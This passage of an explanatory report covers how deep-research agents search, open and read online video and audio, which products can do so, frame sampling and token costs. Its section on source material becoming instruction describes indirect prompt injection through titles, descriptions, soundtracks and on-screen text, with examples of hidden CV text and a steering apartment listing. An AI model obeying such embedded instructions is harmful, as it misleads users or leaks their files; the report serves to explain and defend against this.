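# Video and audio in deep-research agents: what they can find and use, and how recordings can be used to attack them

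## What is a deep-research agent, and why do recordings matter to it?

A deep-research agent is an AI system that plans an investigation, searches the web, reads the results, searches again where something is missing, and then writes an answer or report with sources. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model writes search queries and commands as well as prose, and ordinary software carries out the commands. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer such agents. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for software developers, says that one run can draw on hundreds of sources and can take tens of minutes. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025), a guide for ChatGPT users, recommends the tool for consulting, finance and legal work, where a team has to combine many inputs.

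In retrieval-augmented generation, the older method, software looks up some documents and the model answers from them. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the model in this setup as a passive consumer of what it is given. An agent can search elsewhere if the first results are poor. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides the newer systems into deep-search agents, which look for a particular fact, and deep-research agents, which reconcile many sources in a long report. Both kinds use the same few tools, so both have the same trouble with material that isn't text.

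Much of the information on the web is in lectures, podcasts, news clips, livestream archives and other recordings. Sometimes an article repeats what a recording contains, but often none does. An instructional video may show a hand movement that its description leaves out, and footage of an event may be the only account of what happened there. *Video-Browser* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built to look for such evidence inside online videos. One of the paper's test questions is a useful example of how an agent works.

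### One question, step by step

The question is about an unnamed film in which a wealthy grandfather dies and his grandson must pass twelve tests, the second of which is to form a true friendship. The task is to identify what the friend drank when she appeared before the lawyer to confirm the friendship. The answer is Coca-Cola, and the evidence is a can on a conference table. Plot summaries and the titles or descriptions of clips are unlikely to mention the can.

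Designs differ in detail, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes them as converging on one cycle: plan, retrieve, read, update, and synthesise. When planning, the agent breaks the question into smaller goals and puts them in order. Here it has to identify the film, find footage of the scene with the lawyer, and then look at the drink. In ChatGPT, the user can shape the plan before the search starts.

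Next the agent turns a goal into a search query. The user's own words don't always make a good query. A query about the drink would probably bring up soft-drink advertising, while one about an inheritance and twelve tests has a fair chance of bringing up the film. The search engine returns a ranked list of results. In the minimal design that Yu and colleagues set out, the agent gets a title, an address and a short extract for each result. For a video, the search engine draws these from the metadata, which is the text attached to the recording (its title, description, channel name and tags).

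The agent uses those few lines to choose what to open. If the list holds a trailer, a fan's review and a clip of the lawyer's office, the titles may not reveal which of them shows the can. Liang and colleagues address this with a component called the Watcher, which looks at a few still images from each candidate before choosing.

When an agent opens an item, it normally gets the text of a web page. The web actions in OpenAI's developer guide are searching, opening a page and finding something within a page, all of which suit written material. Page text isn't enough to identify the can in the scene. Another tool has to bring in the recording itself as a transcript, still images or sound, and a transcript would help only if somebody in the scene said the name of the drink.

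The agent then checks whether it has enough to answer. In Liang and colleagues' design, a Checker decides whether to stop or continue, and if it continues, it describes the missing evidence in words. If the agent has so far opened only the trailer, for example, the Checker might report that the lawyer's office has not appeared, and the next query would look for that scene. The cycle repeats until the Checker stops it or the agent reaches a fixed limit on rounds. The last component, the Analyst, then examines the chosen videos closely, using many more still images and a timed transcript, and writes the answer. A full research agent would put that answer in a report, with a link to the video.

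### Not found, not opened, misread

When Liang and colleagues ran this question, their agent found the right scene and the right can, but the can was very small in the picture and the model misidentified the brand as Dr Pepper. The answer included a timestamp, a little over eight minutes into the video, and an assurance that the frame "clearly shows" the brand. The citation was correct, so a reader who trusted it would have had no warning that the brand was wrong.

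That is a recording the agent opened and misread. Things can also go wrong earlier, and the repairs are different.

An agent's search may never find the right recording. Yu and colleagues examined step-by-step logs to classify agents' errors, and they describe queries that are too broad or irrelevant, and agents that keep repeating nearly the same query after it has failed. This can be hard to notice, because the agent may use another recording instead. Liang and colleagues describe a question about a travel show filmed in Iceland, in which an actress pretends to enjoy a food that she finds very unpleasant. The food was sheep's butt, but their agent searched for Icelandic food, settled on fermented shark, and matched the question to footage of a taster it referred to as "himself" in its own explanation.

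An agent may also find a recording but not open it. Sometimes it can't, because its tool for fetching pages handles only text or the site requires visitors to prove they are human. Sometimes it doesn't try, and works only from the short extracts in the search results, which Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming. With video, this failure can look like success because the agent still has a title, a description and an address to cite.

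Misreading includes more than errors of perception. In a basketball question from Liang and colleagues, the agent recognised the plays but credited them to the wrong player, LeBron James, and then named two of his championship teams. Yu and colleagues also found cases where agents retrieved the evidence they needed but left it out of their reasoning.

One of Liang and colleagues' cases doesn't fit this account well. The agent had to find a player's final score in a game. It found the right clip and correctly reported that the clip didn't give the total. Its mistake was to stop there, since a search for the game's written statistics might have found the answer.

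An agent's coverage is the share of relevant recordings, and of the evidence inside them, that it can find and use. A wrong answer alone does not show where coverage failed. The search may never have returned the right video, which better vision cannot fix, or the agent's tools may have been unable to open it, which better queries cannot fix. Yu and colleagues found that agents short of evidence sometimes fill the gap with what the model retains from its training, so a fluent sentence in the finished report may hide a missing recording.

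### How source material can become an instruction

To write an answer, the model needs the question and the evidence together. Liang and colleagues' Analyst receives them in a single message, which starts with the user's question, then gives each video's title, timestamped still images and transcript, and ends with an instruction to answer from this material. Commercial systems also include the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and the output of each tool call, according to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026). All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software divides a model's input.

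A person reading such a message would see where the user's words end and the video begins. The model can use labels and layout to tell them apart, and developers can train it to give these cues weight, but it has no separate place for instructions. David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

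Prompt injection exploits this by getting the model to follow, as an instruction, something the system gave it only as material to work on. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by putting instructions into a web page, document or email that the application fetches during the user's work. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. David C illustrates it with a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden text telling the model to approve it.

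The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website's form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

For the question about the drink, the third party would be whoever uploaded the clip. That person writes the title and description, and can add words to the soundtrack or text to the picture. Any of this that the agent takes in arrives in the same message as the user's question. Experiments are needed to show whether models then follow any instructions it contains.

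An uploader can also lie. A careful agent could check a false description, such as one that names the wrong drink, against the footage, but an injected instruction interferes with that check. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an AI to research apartments, and one listing contains text designed to make the model pick that apartment regardless of the user's stated preferences. The user gets a plausible recommendation and has little reason to suspect it.

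### More to read, more ways in

An agent that doesn't process audio can't receive instructions through a soundtrack. With speech recognition, it can learn what a lecturer said, but anyone who publishes a recording can then put spoken words in front of the model. With still images, it can see objects in the shot, along with any writing somebody has placed there. Brodt and colleagues conclude that every kind of content a model-based application takes in is a potential route for injection. Greshake and colleagues had warned in 2023 that new kinds of input "could open new doors for injections".

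An agent that can use video and audio as well as text has more sources to draw on but is also exposed to more kinds of attack, though the two don't increase in proportion. An agent that reads only text is already exposed to whatever an uploader writes in a description or transcript. Adding video and audio gives attackers another way to try to manipulate the agent, but the model may well ignore any attack in the recording.

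Research agents are more exposed to this than chatbots are. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to agents retrieving from many sources on their own, feeding the result of one tool into the next, and working with less supervision from the user. An early intrusion can also spread, because what the model reads in one round of searching shapes its queries in the next. Greshake and colleagues saw a version of this in the search chatbots of 2023, where an injected prompt could make the model run further searches for evidence to support it, misreport the results, or show sources selectively. OpenAI's developer guide warns that a model that can also read private files may follow an injected instruction to send their contents to an outsider.

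An attacker's recording can fail at the same steps where agents lose ordinary recordings. It has to turn up in a search, the agent has to open it, and the model has to take in the words. Improving any of these steps helps attackers as well as agents looking for evidence. But attackers have an advantage over ordinary uploaders. Whoever posted the film clip was probably not thinking of a question about a drink on a table, and did nothing to help an agent find it. An attacker can write a title and description to match the searches that agents are likely to make, much as Greshake and colleagues described attackers using search engine optimisation to promote poisoned web pages.

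The person who reads the report makes the last check. OpenAI tells users to inspect the citations and review the underlying sources, which is good advice but slow to follow with recordings. Greshake and colleagues thought manipulation was more dangerous when the information is hard to verify, and gave large documents as an example. Long videos are surely another. A reader can search a web page for a brand name in seconds, but to check the can on the table in a video, they have to find the scene and look.

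## Which recordings can today's research agents open?

At the end of 2025, most commercial research tools could not open a video on the web. *Video-BrowseComp* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 210 questions about online video, including search services from Google and OpenAI and one of OpenAI's deep-research models. It reported that most commercial browsing tools worked from text indices (the page's code, metadata and captions) and did not stream the video itself from its URL. To answer a question about a recording, such a tool needed a textual proxy, meaning text about the recording such as a plot summary or match report.

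This remark described how the test was set up, and the paper gave no product-by-product evidence for it. It also concerned browsing tools, not the models behind them. Five months earlier, *Make sense of YouTube videos using Gemini* (You, 2025) had described how developers could paste a YouTube link into a request to Google's Gemini models, so those models could already take in an online video if a programmer supplied it.

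A year later, the research products still lag behind the models. The clearest change came in April 2026, when Google announced that its Deep Research agent accepts audio and video from the user. But neither that announcement nor OpenAI's help page describes an agent that finds a video on the web during its research and watches it. Anthropic lists only text and images as inputs for its Claude models.

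### Four separate abilities

Suppose a journalist wants to know what a mayor promised at a public meeting, and the only record is a two-hour video. The agent has to accept an upload if the journalist has the file, open the link if the journalist has only that, and find the video itself if the journalist has neither. It also has to give the minute at which the mayor speaks so that the journalist can check the answer. A product can have any one of these abilities without the others.

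| Product | Accepts an uploaded recording | Opens one from an address | Finds one by itself | Cites a moment in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | Accepts files; no mention of recordings | No mention | Searches the web; no mention of recordings | Links to sources; no mention of timestamps |
| Gemini Deep Research agent, for developers | Audio and video, according to the launch announcement | Its tool for opening addresses excludes video and audio | Searches the web; the announcement mentions recordings only as user input | Cites sources; the announcement does not mention timestamps |
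| Deep Research in the Gemini app | Accepts files and images; no mention of recordings | No mention | Uses Google Search; no mention of recordings | No mention |
| Gemini app, ordinary chat | Yes, with limits on length | Answers questions about YouTube videos | Yes, on YouTube | No mention |
| Gemini API, the programming interface to the models | Yes | Yes, for public YouTube videos | The developer supplies the video | Yes, by minute and second |
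| Claude research mode | Claude's upload list has only documents and images | The developers' fetch tool opens only text and PDFs | Searches the web | Gives citations; the fetch tool can point to a passage of text |

"No mention" doesn't mean "no". Products sometimes do more than their developers have written down, and sometimes less.

### Handing over a file

According to OpenAI's current help page, *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, paying users can attach an audio file and ask for a transcript, but only with GPT-6 at its "Instant" setting and for recordings of up to six minutes. The newer GPT-6.2 does not transcribe uploaded audio in ordinary chat, and transcription is also unavailable in Work and Codex, two other modes of the product. The audio upload feature rejects files it identifies as video.

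It is unclear whether any of this carries over to deep research. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* lists the public web, uploaded files and connected apps as sources the agent can use, but doesn't specify whether uploaded files can include recordings. OpenAI also says that its latest models power deep research by default. If that means GPT-6.2, the journalist probably can't get a transcript within a research run.

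ChatGPT may have accepted more in the past. In *Add native MP4/video analysis to ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user says they regularly uploaded screen recordings for ChatGPT to review. The last successful upload was on 17 August 2026. By 21 August, even a two-second clip failed, although screenshots still worked in the same conversation. One person's report can't show that OpenAI withdrew a feature, but users who rely on an undocumented ability can evidently lose it suddenly.

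Google gives inconsistent accounts of which files its research agent accepts. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026), which announced the current version on 21 April, says that developers can give it PDFs, data tables, images, audio and video. Google's guide for those developers, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, describes the inputs as "including images and documents (PDFs)". *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, a guide for customers of Google's cloud service, lists only text and PDF. Both guides give the same version name for the agent. The developer guide's list could be incomplete, since it says "including", and the cloud service may accept fewer types of file. A developer would have to upload a recording to find out whether the agent accepts it.

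The ordinary Gemini app is better documented. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* sets a limit of five minutes of video in total, or one hour on a paid plan, so the two-hour meeting would be too long under either limit. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* says users can add files and images to a research request, but not whether these can include video or whether the same limits apply.

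Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* lists document and image formats but no audio or video formats, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as inputs that all current Claude models support. The journalist would have to turn the meeting recording into a transcript or still images before Claude could use it.

### Opening a link

The Gemini API has the most complete documented access to online video. According to *Video understanding*, a Google guide from the period of the Gemini 3 models, a developer can include the addresses of up to ten public YouTube videos in a request, and the model uses both the picture and the sound. The developer can also limit the request to one part of a video, which would help with a two-hour meeting if somebody already knew roughly when the mayor spoke.

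Google's models can watch a YouTube video from its address, but its research agent may not be able to. Haas and Tadepalli say that the agent can use URL Context, a tool that retrieves the content of web addresses for a model. Google's documentation, *URL context*, lists text, images and PDFs as content the tool can extract. It excludes YouTube videos and other video and audio files, and refers developers to separate functions for analysing them.

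In practice, the tool may not report a failure. *Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, a developer's published test results, records three attempts to open a YouTube address. The tool reported success each time and returned between 1,288 and 1,570 tokens. Google's video guide puts ordinary video at about 300 tokens per second, so that would cover about five seconds of footage. The tool more likely fetched text from the page, such as the title and description. An agent that receives a success message and a few paragraphs of text has little reason to suspect that it hasn't seen the video.

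Anthropic's guide *Web fetch tool*, which dates from the Claude 4.6 models, describes the tool that developers use to let Claude open web pages. Anthropic doesn't say there whether its research mode uses the same tool. According to the guide, the tool handles only text and PDFs and returns an error for anything else. It also can't read websites that build their pages with JavaScript in the visitor's browser, as many video sites do, so Claude might not get even the description under a video. The tool opens only addresses that the user has supplied or that earlier searches and fetches have returned, so Claude can't guess a recording's address and try it.

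### Finding the recording, and the minute

The ordinary Gemini app comes closest to meeting the journalist's third need. Google says users can ask the app to find YouTube videos on a subject and then ask about their contents. Its example is a search for ways to get grape juice out of a wool rug, followed by a request to summarise the first video. Users must be signed in and let Google keep a record of their activity in the app. Google says only that the app uses "public information from YouTube". It doesn't say whether the model watches the video or reads its captions, which would matter a great deal for a silent demonstration of stain removal.

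Deep Research in the same app starts from Google Search, and Google's help page doesn't specify whether a research run can use the YouTube feature. ChatGPT's deep research searches the public web, and users can restrict it to chosen sites. They could therefore limit it to a video platform, but this changes only where the agent looks. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* describes a series of searches in which each builds on the last. These searches may well find the right video's page, but the agent still needs a tool that can open the recording.

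Developers can supply such a tool because Google's agent works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside software. A programmer could write an MCP service that takes a YouTube address, passes it to the Gemini API and returns a description of the video. Haas and Tadepalli mention suppliers of financial data as partners for such connections, but not video, so this is possible but not an existing feature. The Video-Browser agent already had video tools, but it is a research system, not a product on sale.

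The Gemini API can identify the minute at which the mayor speaks. A developer can ask the model to add timestamps to its description or ask what happens at a given time. OpenAI promises "citations or source links" in deep research reports, and Haas and Tadepalli promise fully cited reports, but none of them mention timestamps. Anthropic's fetch tool can record the positions of the first and last characters of the passage that Claude relied on. If a transcript is published as a web page, these positions would lead the journalist to the right sentence, but to the right minute only if the transcript includes the times.

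### Podcasts and other audio

Audio is often harder to get into these products than video. The Gemini API accepts the URL of a public YouTube video, but URL Context does not open audio files, and Anthropic's fetch tool cannot read a podcast episode that exists only as audio.

Uploading an episode is possible but awkward. OpenAI's six-minute limit is shorter than most interviews. The company says ChatGPT may process longer recordings in smaller sections where its Data Analysis feature is available, but very long ones may time out. It also warns that transcripts may contain errors, performance may vary between languages and speaker identification may be unreliable. Wrong speaker labels are especially risky in research, because a report could attribute the interviewer's suggestion to the guest. The Gemini app accepts ten minutes of audio in total, or more on a paid plan.

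ChatGPT may let a user attach and preview a recording even where the model can't transcribe it, so the user could reasonably assume that the model has processed the audio. Similar confusion is possible with Claude. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as understanding text "including voice dictation". This lets users speak a question aloud, but Anthropic does not list audio as a separate input, and users can't give Claude a recording such as a podcast.

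An agent that reads only text can access a podcast episode as easily as an article if the publisher posts a transcript. Otherwise, it has just the title and show notes, which may name the guest and the subject but are unlikely to include what the guest said.

ChatGPT accepts an MP4 file that contains only sound but rejects one that it identifies as video. The journalist could therefore save the sound of the mayor's speech as a separate file and upload up to six minutes of it. The audio would leave out anything important that the mayor pointed to on a slide but didn't say.

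### Recordings that stay out of reach

Some recordings are unavailable because they lack speech or captions. A user can add notebooks, which are collections of sources, to a Deep Research request in the Gemini app. These notebooks can include YouTube videos, but according to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, they import only the transcript text, and only from public videos with captions, whether written by the uploader or generated by software. Videos without speech aren't supported, so security-camera footage, a silent film or an experiment recorded without commentary would be unavailable. Even when a video has speech, the import would leave out anything shown but not mentioned, such as the can on the lawyer's table.

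Google also warns that a notebook may be unable to import a video during the first 72 hours after its upload. For breaking news, this may rule out the best evidence when people most want it. The archive of a recently ended livestream is likely to have the same problem. A stream still in progress is even harder to use because there is no finished file to upload and no complete transcript to read.

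Access also depends on where the publisher has put the recording. When a notebook imports a web page, it takes the text and leaves out any embedded video. The Gemini API does not accept private or unlisted YouTube videos. Anyone with the link can watch an unlisted video, but it does not appear in searches. If the council shares its meeting this way, the journalist can play the video in a browser but can't pass the link to the model. URL Context can't open pages behind a paywall or login, which excludes many paid courses and subscription news channels.

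The direct method in Google's guide works with only one video platform, YouTube, which Google owns. The guide also mentions loading files from external addresses, but a clip's page in a short-video app is not a media file. Someone would have to obtain the file first, and the platform may forbid automated downloading in its terms or block visitors that behave like software. Research agents may therefore be unable to open even a clip that millions of people have watched.

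Even a supported route can fail. In *Recent YouTube Videos Inaccessible via Gemini-3-Flash-Preview API*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports that errors on YouTube videos had risen at least tenfold since 28 December and that the error messages didn't explain why. For one video of under three minutes, the service returned an empty answer, but its usage record counted about 44,000 tokens of video and 5,000 of audio. At the rates in Google's guide, that is roughly the full length of the clip, so the service had apparently taken in the whole recording.

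## How is a recording turned into something a model can read?

Before a language model can use a recording, software has to turn the file, or some text about it, into tokens. An agent can read the metadata, read a published transcript, run speech recognition and read the result, look at selected still images, or pass the sound and picture to a model that accepts them directly. Each method omits some of the information in the recording, and the most expensive can cost over a thousand times as much as the cheapest.

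In the council meeting example, suppose the mayor puts up a map, runs a finger along one street and says with a sigh, "We'll do this one by spring", and somebody in the audience laughs.

### Text about the recording, and text from it

Metadata, such as a recording's description, uses the fewest tokens. Google equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, so a 200-word description is roughly 250 to 330 tokens. Metadata usually describes the recording as a whole, so the agent would probably learn that a council meeting took place but not what the mayor promised.

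A published transcript keeps the words in order, often with timestamps. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, an hour of talk is 9,000 words, or 11,000 to 15,000 tokens. The agent would easily find the mayor's sentence. It would not get the sigh, the laugh or the map, and nobody could tell from the text alone which street the mayor meant.

If no transcript exists, a developer can build a cascaded pipeline, in which one program turns the speech into text and a language model reads only the text. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the early way of giving language models audio, and notes that the conversion loses acoustic information and adds delay. The language model also receives any transcription errors and can't check them against the sound. But the pipeline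 works on recordings that nobody has captioned, and it produces a written record that a person can search and quote. In practice, this text often differs little from a published transcript, because many captions on video sites also come from speech recognition.

### Still images and their times

Video usually runs at 24 to 30 images a second, and neighbouring images are nearly identical. Most systems therefore use frame sampling, which means showing the model a small selection of the images. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, set out what typically happens to each one:

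1. A visual encoder, a neural network trained on pictures and their captions, turns the frame into a grid of tokens, each covering one patch of the picture.
2. Software shrinks the grid to save space. A grid of 14 by 14 might become 7 by 7, which leaves 49 tokens out of 196.
3. A component called the projector converts these tokens into the same numerical form as the words of the user's question.
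4. The language model receives the pictures and the question as one sequence and writes its answer.

Choosing frames discards everything that happens between them. Shrinking the grid discards fine detail, because neighbouring patches merge. A model could probably still recognise a map that fills the screen, but it might not be able to read the street names or the brand on a small can. Developers can keep more detail by using more tokens per frame. Google's *Media resolution*, a guide to the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, lists a default of 70 tokens per video frame and recommends the high setting, which uses 280, for dense text and small details.

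Frames also need timestamps. Without them, the model can't match the map to the words "this one" in a transcript, or tell the reader which minute to check. The order of the frames also carries information. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Moment-Video* with 1,000 questions about brief events in videos. Shuffling the frames reduced the accuracy of one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 27.3% to 19.4% overall, and from 21.4% to 11.0% on questions that involved counting. Questions about whether something had happened at all were no harder, which makes sense because a single frame can answer many of them.

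### Sound without a transcript

Unlike a cascaded pipeline, a native model takes in sound or video without first turning it into text, so it receives the sound itself, including sighs and laughs. But it can still miss what happens between the video frames it is given. By default, Google gives its Gemini models one frame for each second of video, along with a single channel of sound and a timestamp every second.

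Native models take in sound in three main ways, according to Chen and colleagues. All three have to fit sound into a system built for text, which represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding.

In the discrete-token design, software measures the signal's acoustic features and replaces each measurement with the closest entry in a fixed catalogue. The entry's number becomes an audio token, and the developers add these tokens to the model's vocabulary alongside words. This represents meaning efficiently, but the model can't distinguish two sounds that match the same entry. If the catalogue is too coarse, a weary "by spring" and a cheerful one could become the same tokens.

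In the continuous-feature design, a small network called an adapter projects the acoustic measurements into the numerical space that the model uses for text, so a stretch of sound becomes a list of numbers much like a word's embedding. This preserves more acoustic detail than matching the measurements to a limited catalogue of entries, but the adapter has to learn which differences matter and may lose some of them. Hybrid models feed the language model both catalogue tokens and projected features.

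These designs determine how much of the sigh can reach the model, though the model may still not interpret it. They also allow attacks that a transcript would filter out, which are the main subject of Chen and colleagues' paper.

### The price of an hour

Gemini models currently use 25 tokens for each second of a video's sound at every setting, so an hour of sound takes 3,600 × 25 = 90,000 tokens, six to eight times as many as a transcript of the same talk. At the default rate of one frame a second and 70 tokens a frame, the pictures add 3,600 × 70 = 252,000 tokens. Developers can change the frame rate, and one of Google's examples uses one frame every two seconds.

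| Sampling rate | Frames in an hour | Total with sound, default detail | Total with sound, high detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame every two seconds | 1,800 | 216,000 tokens | 594,000 tokens |
| One frame a second | 3,600 | 342,000 tokens | 1,098,000 tokens |

Halving the number of frames cuts the default total by only 37%, because the sound takes the same number of tokens either way. Google's video guide uses slightly different rates, which give about 100 tokens a second by default, or 360,000 an hour. The previous section used about 300 tokens a second for ordinary video, but the guide now lists that as the rate for high detail.

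A model's context window is the limit on how much it can take in at once. Google says a window of one million tokens can hold up to about three hours of video by default, or one hour at high detail. If a search returned ten hour-long videos, watching them all at one frame a second would take 3.4 million tokens. Watching them at one frame every two seconds would still take 2.2 million, more than twice the window.

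The agent could watch the ten videos one at a time, but every token costs money, and a research run involves many searches. An agent that watched a hundred hour-long videos in a run would need 34 million tokens. Transcripts of the ten videos would take at most 150,000 tokens, and their descriptions perhaps 3,000. An agent therefore has to use text or, like Video-Browser's Watcher, a few frames to decide which recordings to watch.

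### Sixteen frames in two minutes

At one frame a second, the number of frames grows with the length of the video. Many open models instead take a fixed number, such as 8, 16 or 32. Cao and colleagues give the example of a two-minute video from which a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames. The 15 gaps between those frames each last 120 ÷ 15 = 8 seconds. A four-second clip can fit inside one of these gaps, so that a person watching the video would see it but the model would receive no frame from it.

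If frames are *s* seconds apart and a shorter clip of *d* seconds is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that a frame falls within the clip is *d*/*s*. This is because the clip must start in the last *d* seconds before the next frame, and those seconds make up *d*/*s* of the gap between frames. Here the chance is 4/8, or one half. In a real two-minute video it is about 48%, because the clip has to finish before the video does. If *d* is at least as long as *s*, some frame always falls within the clip.

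Small changes to the set-up can determine whether any sampled frame shows a short clip. With 32 frames, the spacing drops to 3.9 seconds, so at least one frame will show a four-second clip. With 16 frames spread over an hour, the spacing is four minutes and the chance that a frame shows the clip is one in sixty. At Gemini's default rate, at least four frames would show it.

Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether people can rely on these models to warn them about harmful material. In August 2025 they reported tests of five open models, using 200 ordinary videos into which they had inserted scenes of violence, crime or pornography. In one test, a four-second harmful clip replaced part of the video at a random point. In another, a small harmful clip played in the corner of every frame, and in a third, a see-through harmful clip covered the whole picture throughout. The researchers kept all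 of this clearly visible to human viewers. They then asked each model whether the video contained the type of material in question, and counted how often it wrongly answered no. These are the average rates across the five models:

| Test | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second clip | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Small picture in the corner | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| See-through overlay | 93% | 82% | 93% |

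Sampling gaps can't explain most of these misses. A model that took 16 frames from a two-minute video and reported whatever they showed would miss about half the four-second clips, but the models tested missed nearly all of them. In the other two tests, the harmful material was in every frame, so sampling couldn't have skipped it, and the models still usually answered no.

Cao and colleagues also blame two later steps: shrinking the grid, which weakens anything small, and the language model's tendency to give pictures less weight than text. They tested the second explanation by having the visual encoder from one model, LLaVA-Video-7B, classify videos on its own. It recognised harmful videos much more often than the complete model did, and was about equally good at recognising harmless ones. Evidently, the encoder had captured some evidence that did not affect the complete model's answer.

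The rates are an imperfect measure of perception, because a model inclined to answer no to this kind of question would do badly whatever it had received. But the models could say yes, and one of them missed only 41% of the pornographic clips in the corner. In every published example where a model said yes and the researchers asked for details, it got the time wrong. For a clip that ran from 0:51 to 0:54 in a video of under two minutes, the model gave a time of 59 minutes. A research agent that cited such a time would direct its reader past the end of the video.

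The five models were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, and the researchers tested no commercial ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The problem has persisted in later tests, though. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* that cleaning up the frames after sampling rarely led a model to detect what it had missed.

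### More frames, or better ones

Raising the frame rate narrows the gaps between frames, which helps up to a point. Liu and colleagues timed 609 of the events in their Moment-Video questions and found that 88% lasted a second or less. By the *d*/*s* rule, a half-second event has an even chance of appearing in any frame at one frame a second. At five frames a second, it always appears in at least two. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of the questions correctly at one frame a second and 38.3% at five, but did slightly worse at 8 and 16. People who answered a sample of the questions got 84% right. An hour of video at five frames a second would also need 1.35 million tokens at Google's default rates.

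The alternative is to keep the number of frames fixed and choose them according to the question. *APS* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes one frame per second and uses a small image-and-text model to score how well each matches the question. It divides the video wherever the pattern of scores changes, gives more frames to longer or more relevant stretches, and picks the highest-scoring frames within each. Choosing 32 frames this way, instead of spacing them evenly, raised the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 59.7% to 62.3% on one test of long videos, from 60.7% to 69.6% on another and from 58.0% to 63.8% on a third. APS beat even spacing in all nine combinations of model and test, while two rival selectors did worse than even spacing in some of them.

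Such gains persist when the model is given more frames. Another selector, *MarKey* (2026), was still about four percentage points ahead of even spacing at 128 frames. Sometimes fewer frames work better. *MetaSampling* (Dahal and Banerjee, 2026) redistributes the frames that existing selectors choose. In its best result, it raised accuracy from 47.4% to 50.7% while cutting the average number of frames from 64 to 52, but on average accuracy hardly changed. In a separate test, using the spare frames raised accuracy by another half a point and the time per question by 13%.

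Selecting frames also takes computation, because software has to examine many frames to find the relevant ones. *FORTE* (2026) sets separate limits on how many frames the selector may score and how many the model receives. A research agent with ten candidate videos would have to do this scoring in addition to its other work.

A more basic limit is that a selector that starts from one frame a second can't choose a moment that fell between those frames, and if it concentrates on one promising stretch, it may neglect another. Liu and colleagues found this with their 609 brief events. Sixty-four evenly spaced frames caught 582 of them, while two question-guided selectors with the same number of frames caught between 559 and 567. Neither selector consistently improved the answers. APS was not one of the two, but the tests on which it did well don't focus on events this short.

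*The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested how much ideal frame selection could help by giving Gemini a group of frames centred on each event, using event times that no real selector would know. On videos of a bouncing ball, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%, whereas a higher regular frame rate helped mainly when there were few events to count. Better sampling would have corrected few of the errors that open models made on Moment-Video, which has more realistic footage. In a sample of 300 questions at eight frames a second, human reviewers judged that the frames contained enough evidence to answer more than 90% of them, but the models checked got only 21% to 32% of those right.

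### Letting the model choose what to watch

On 1 September 2026, Google announced a newer approach, in which the model decides as it goes which part of a video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to load frames, sound or transcript (Doshi and Lučić, 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*). It might read the transcript of the council meeting, find the words "by spring", and then load a few seconds of video around them to look at the map. The model thus searches and reads within one recording, using the same cycle as a research agent. Developers can use this mode through the Gemini API on uploaded files and YouTube videos, but the announcement doesn't mention Google's Deep Research agent.

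Doshi and Lučić report up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy than with fixed sampling at one frame a second. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the two figures come from different tests, and the test with the largest reduction in tokens showed the smallest gain in accuracy. In an example from Google's documentation, a one-hour lecture falls from about 1.08 million tokens to about 108,000. The starting figure matches the rate for high detail. Compared with the default of 360,000 tokens, the reduction would be 70%.

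That is still a large saving, and it makes watching a recording more practical for an agent that has already narrowed its list, but ten such lectures would take more than a million tokens. Google recommends the older fixed mode for clips under five minutes when speed matters, and for work that needs precision across the whole clip. In the new mode, the model skips some parts of a long video and uses what it has already read to choose what to load next. If the mayor said nothing more but later crossed the street off the map, the model would have no reason from the transcript to load that part of the video.

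## Why do agents fail to find the right video?

Agents often don't find the right recording, and then being able to pick out the right seconds of one is no use. In the October 2026 version of *Video-Browser*, Liang and colleagues gave agents 450 questions about online videos. Even with the best set-up, the right video never appeared in the search results for more than half of the questions. The researchers attribute this mainly to video search engines matching queries against metadata, while the questions ask about things a viewer would see on the screen. Other evidence suggests that agents also fail because they repeat failed searches, look mostly for text and misread videos they do find.

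### A test with a fixed collection

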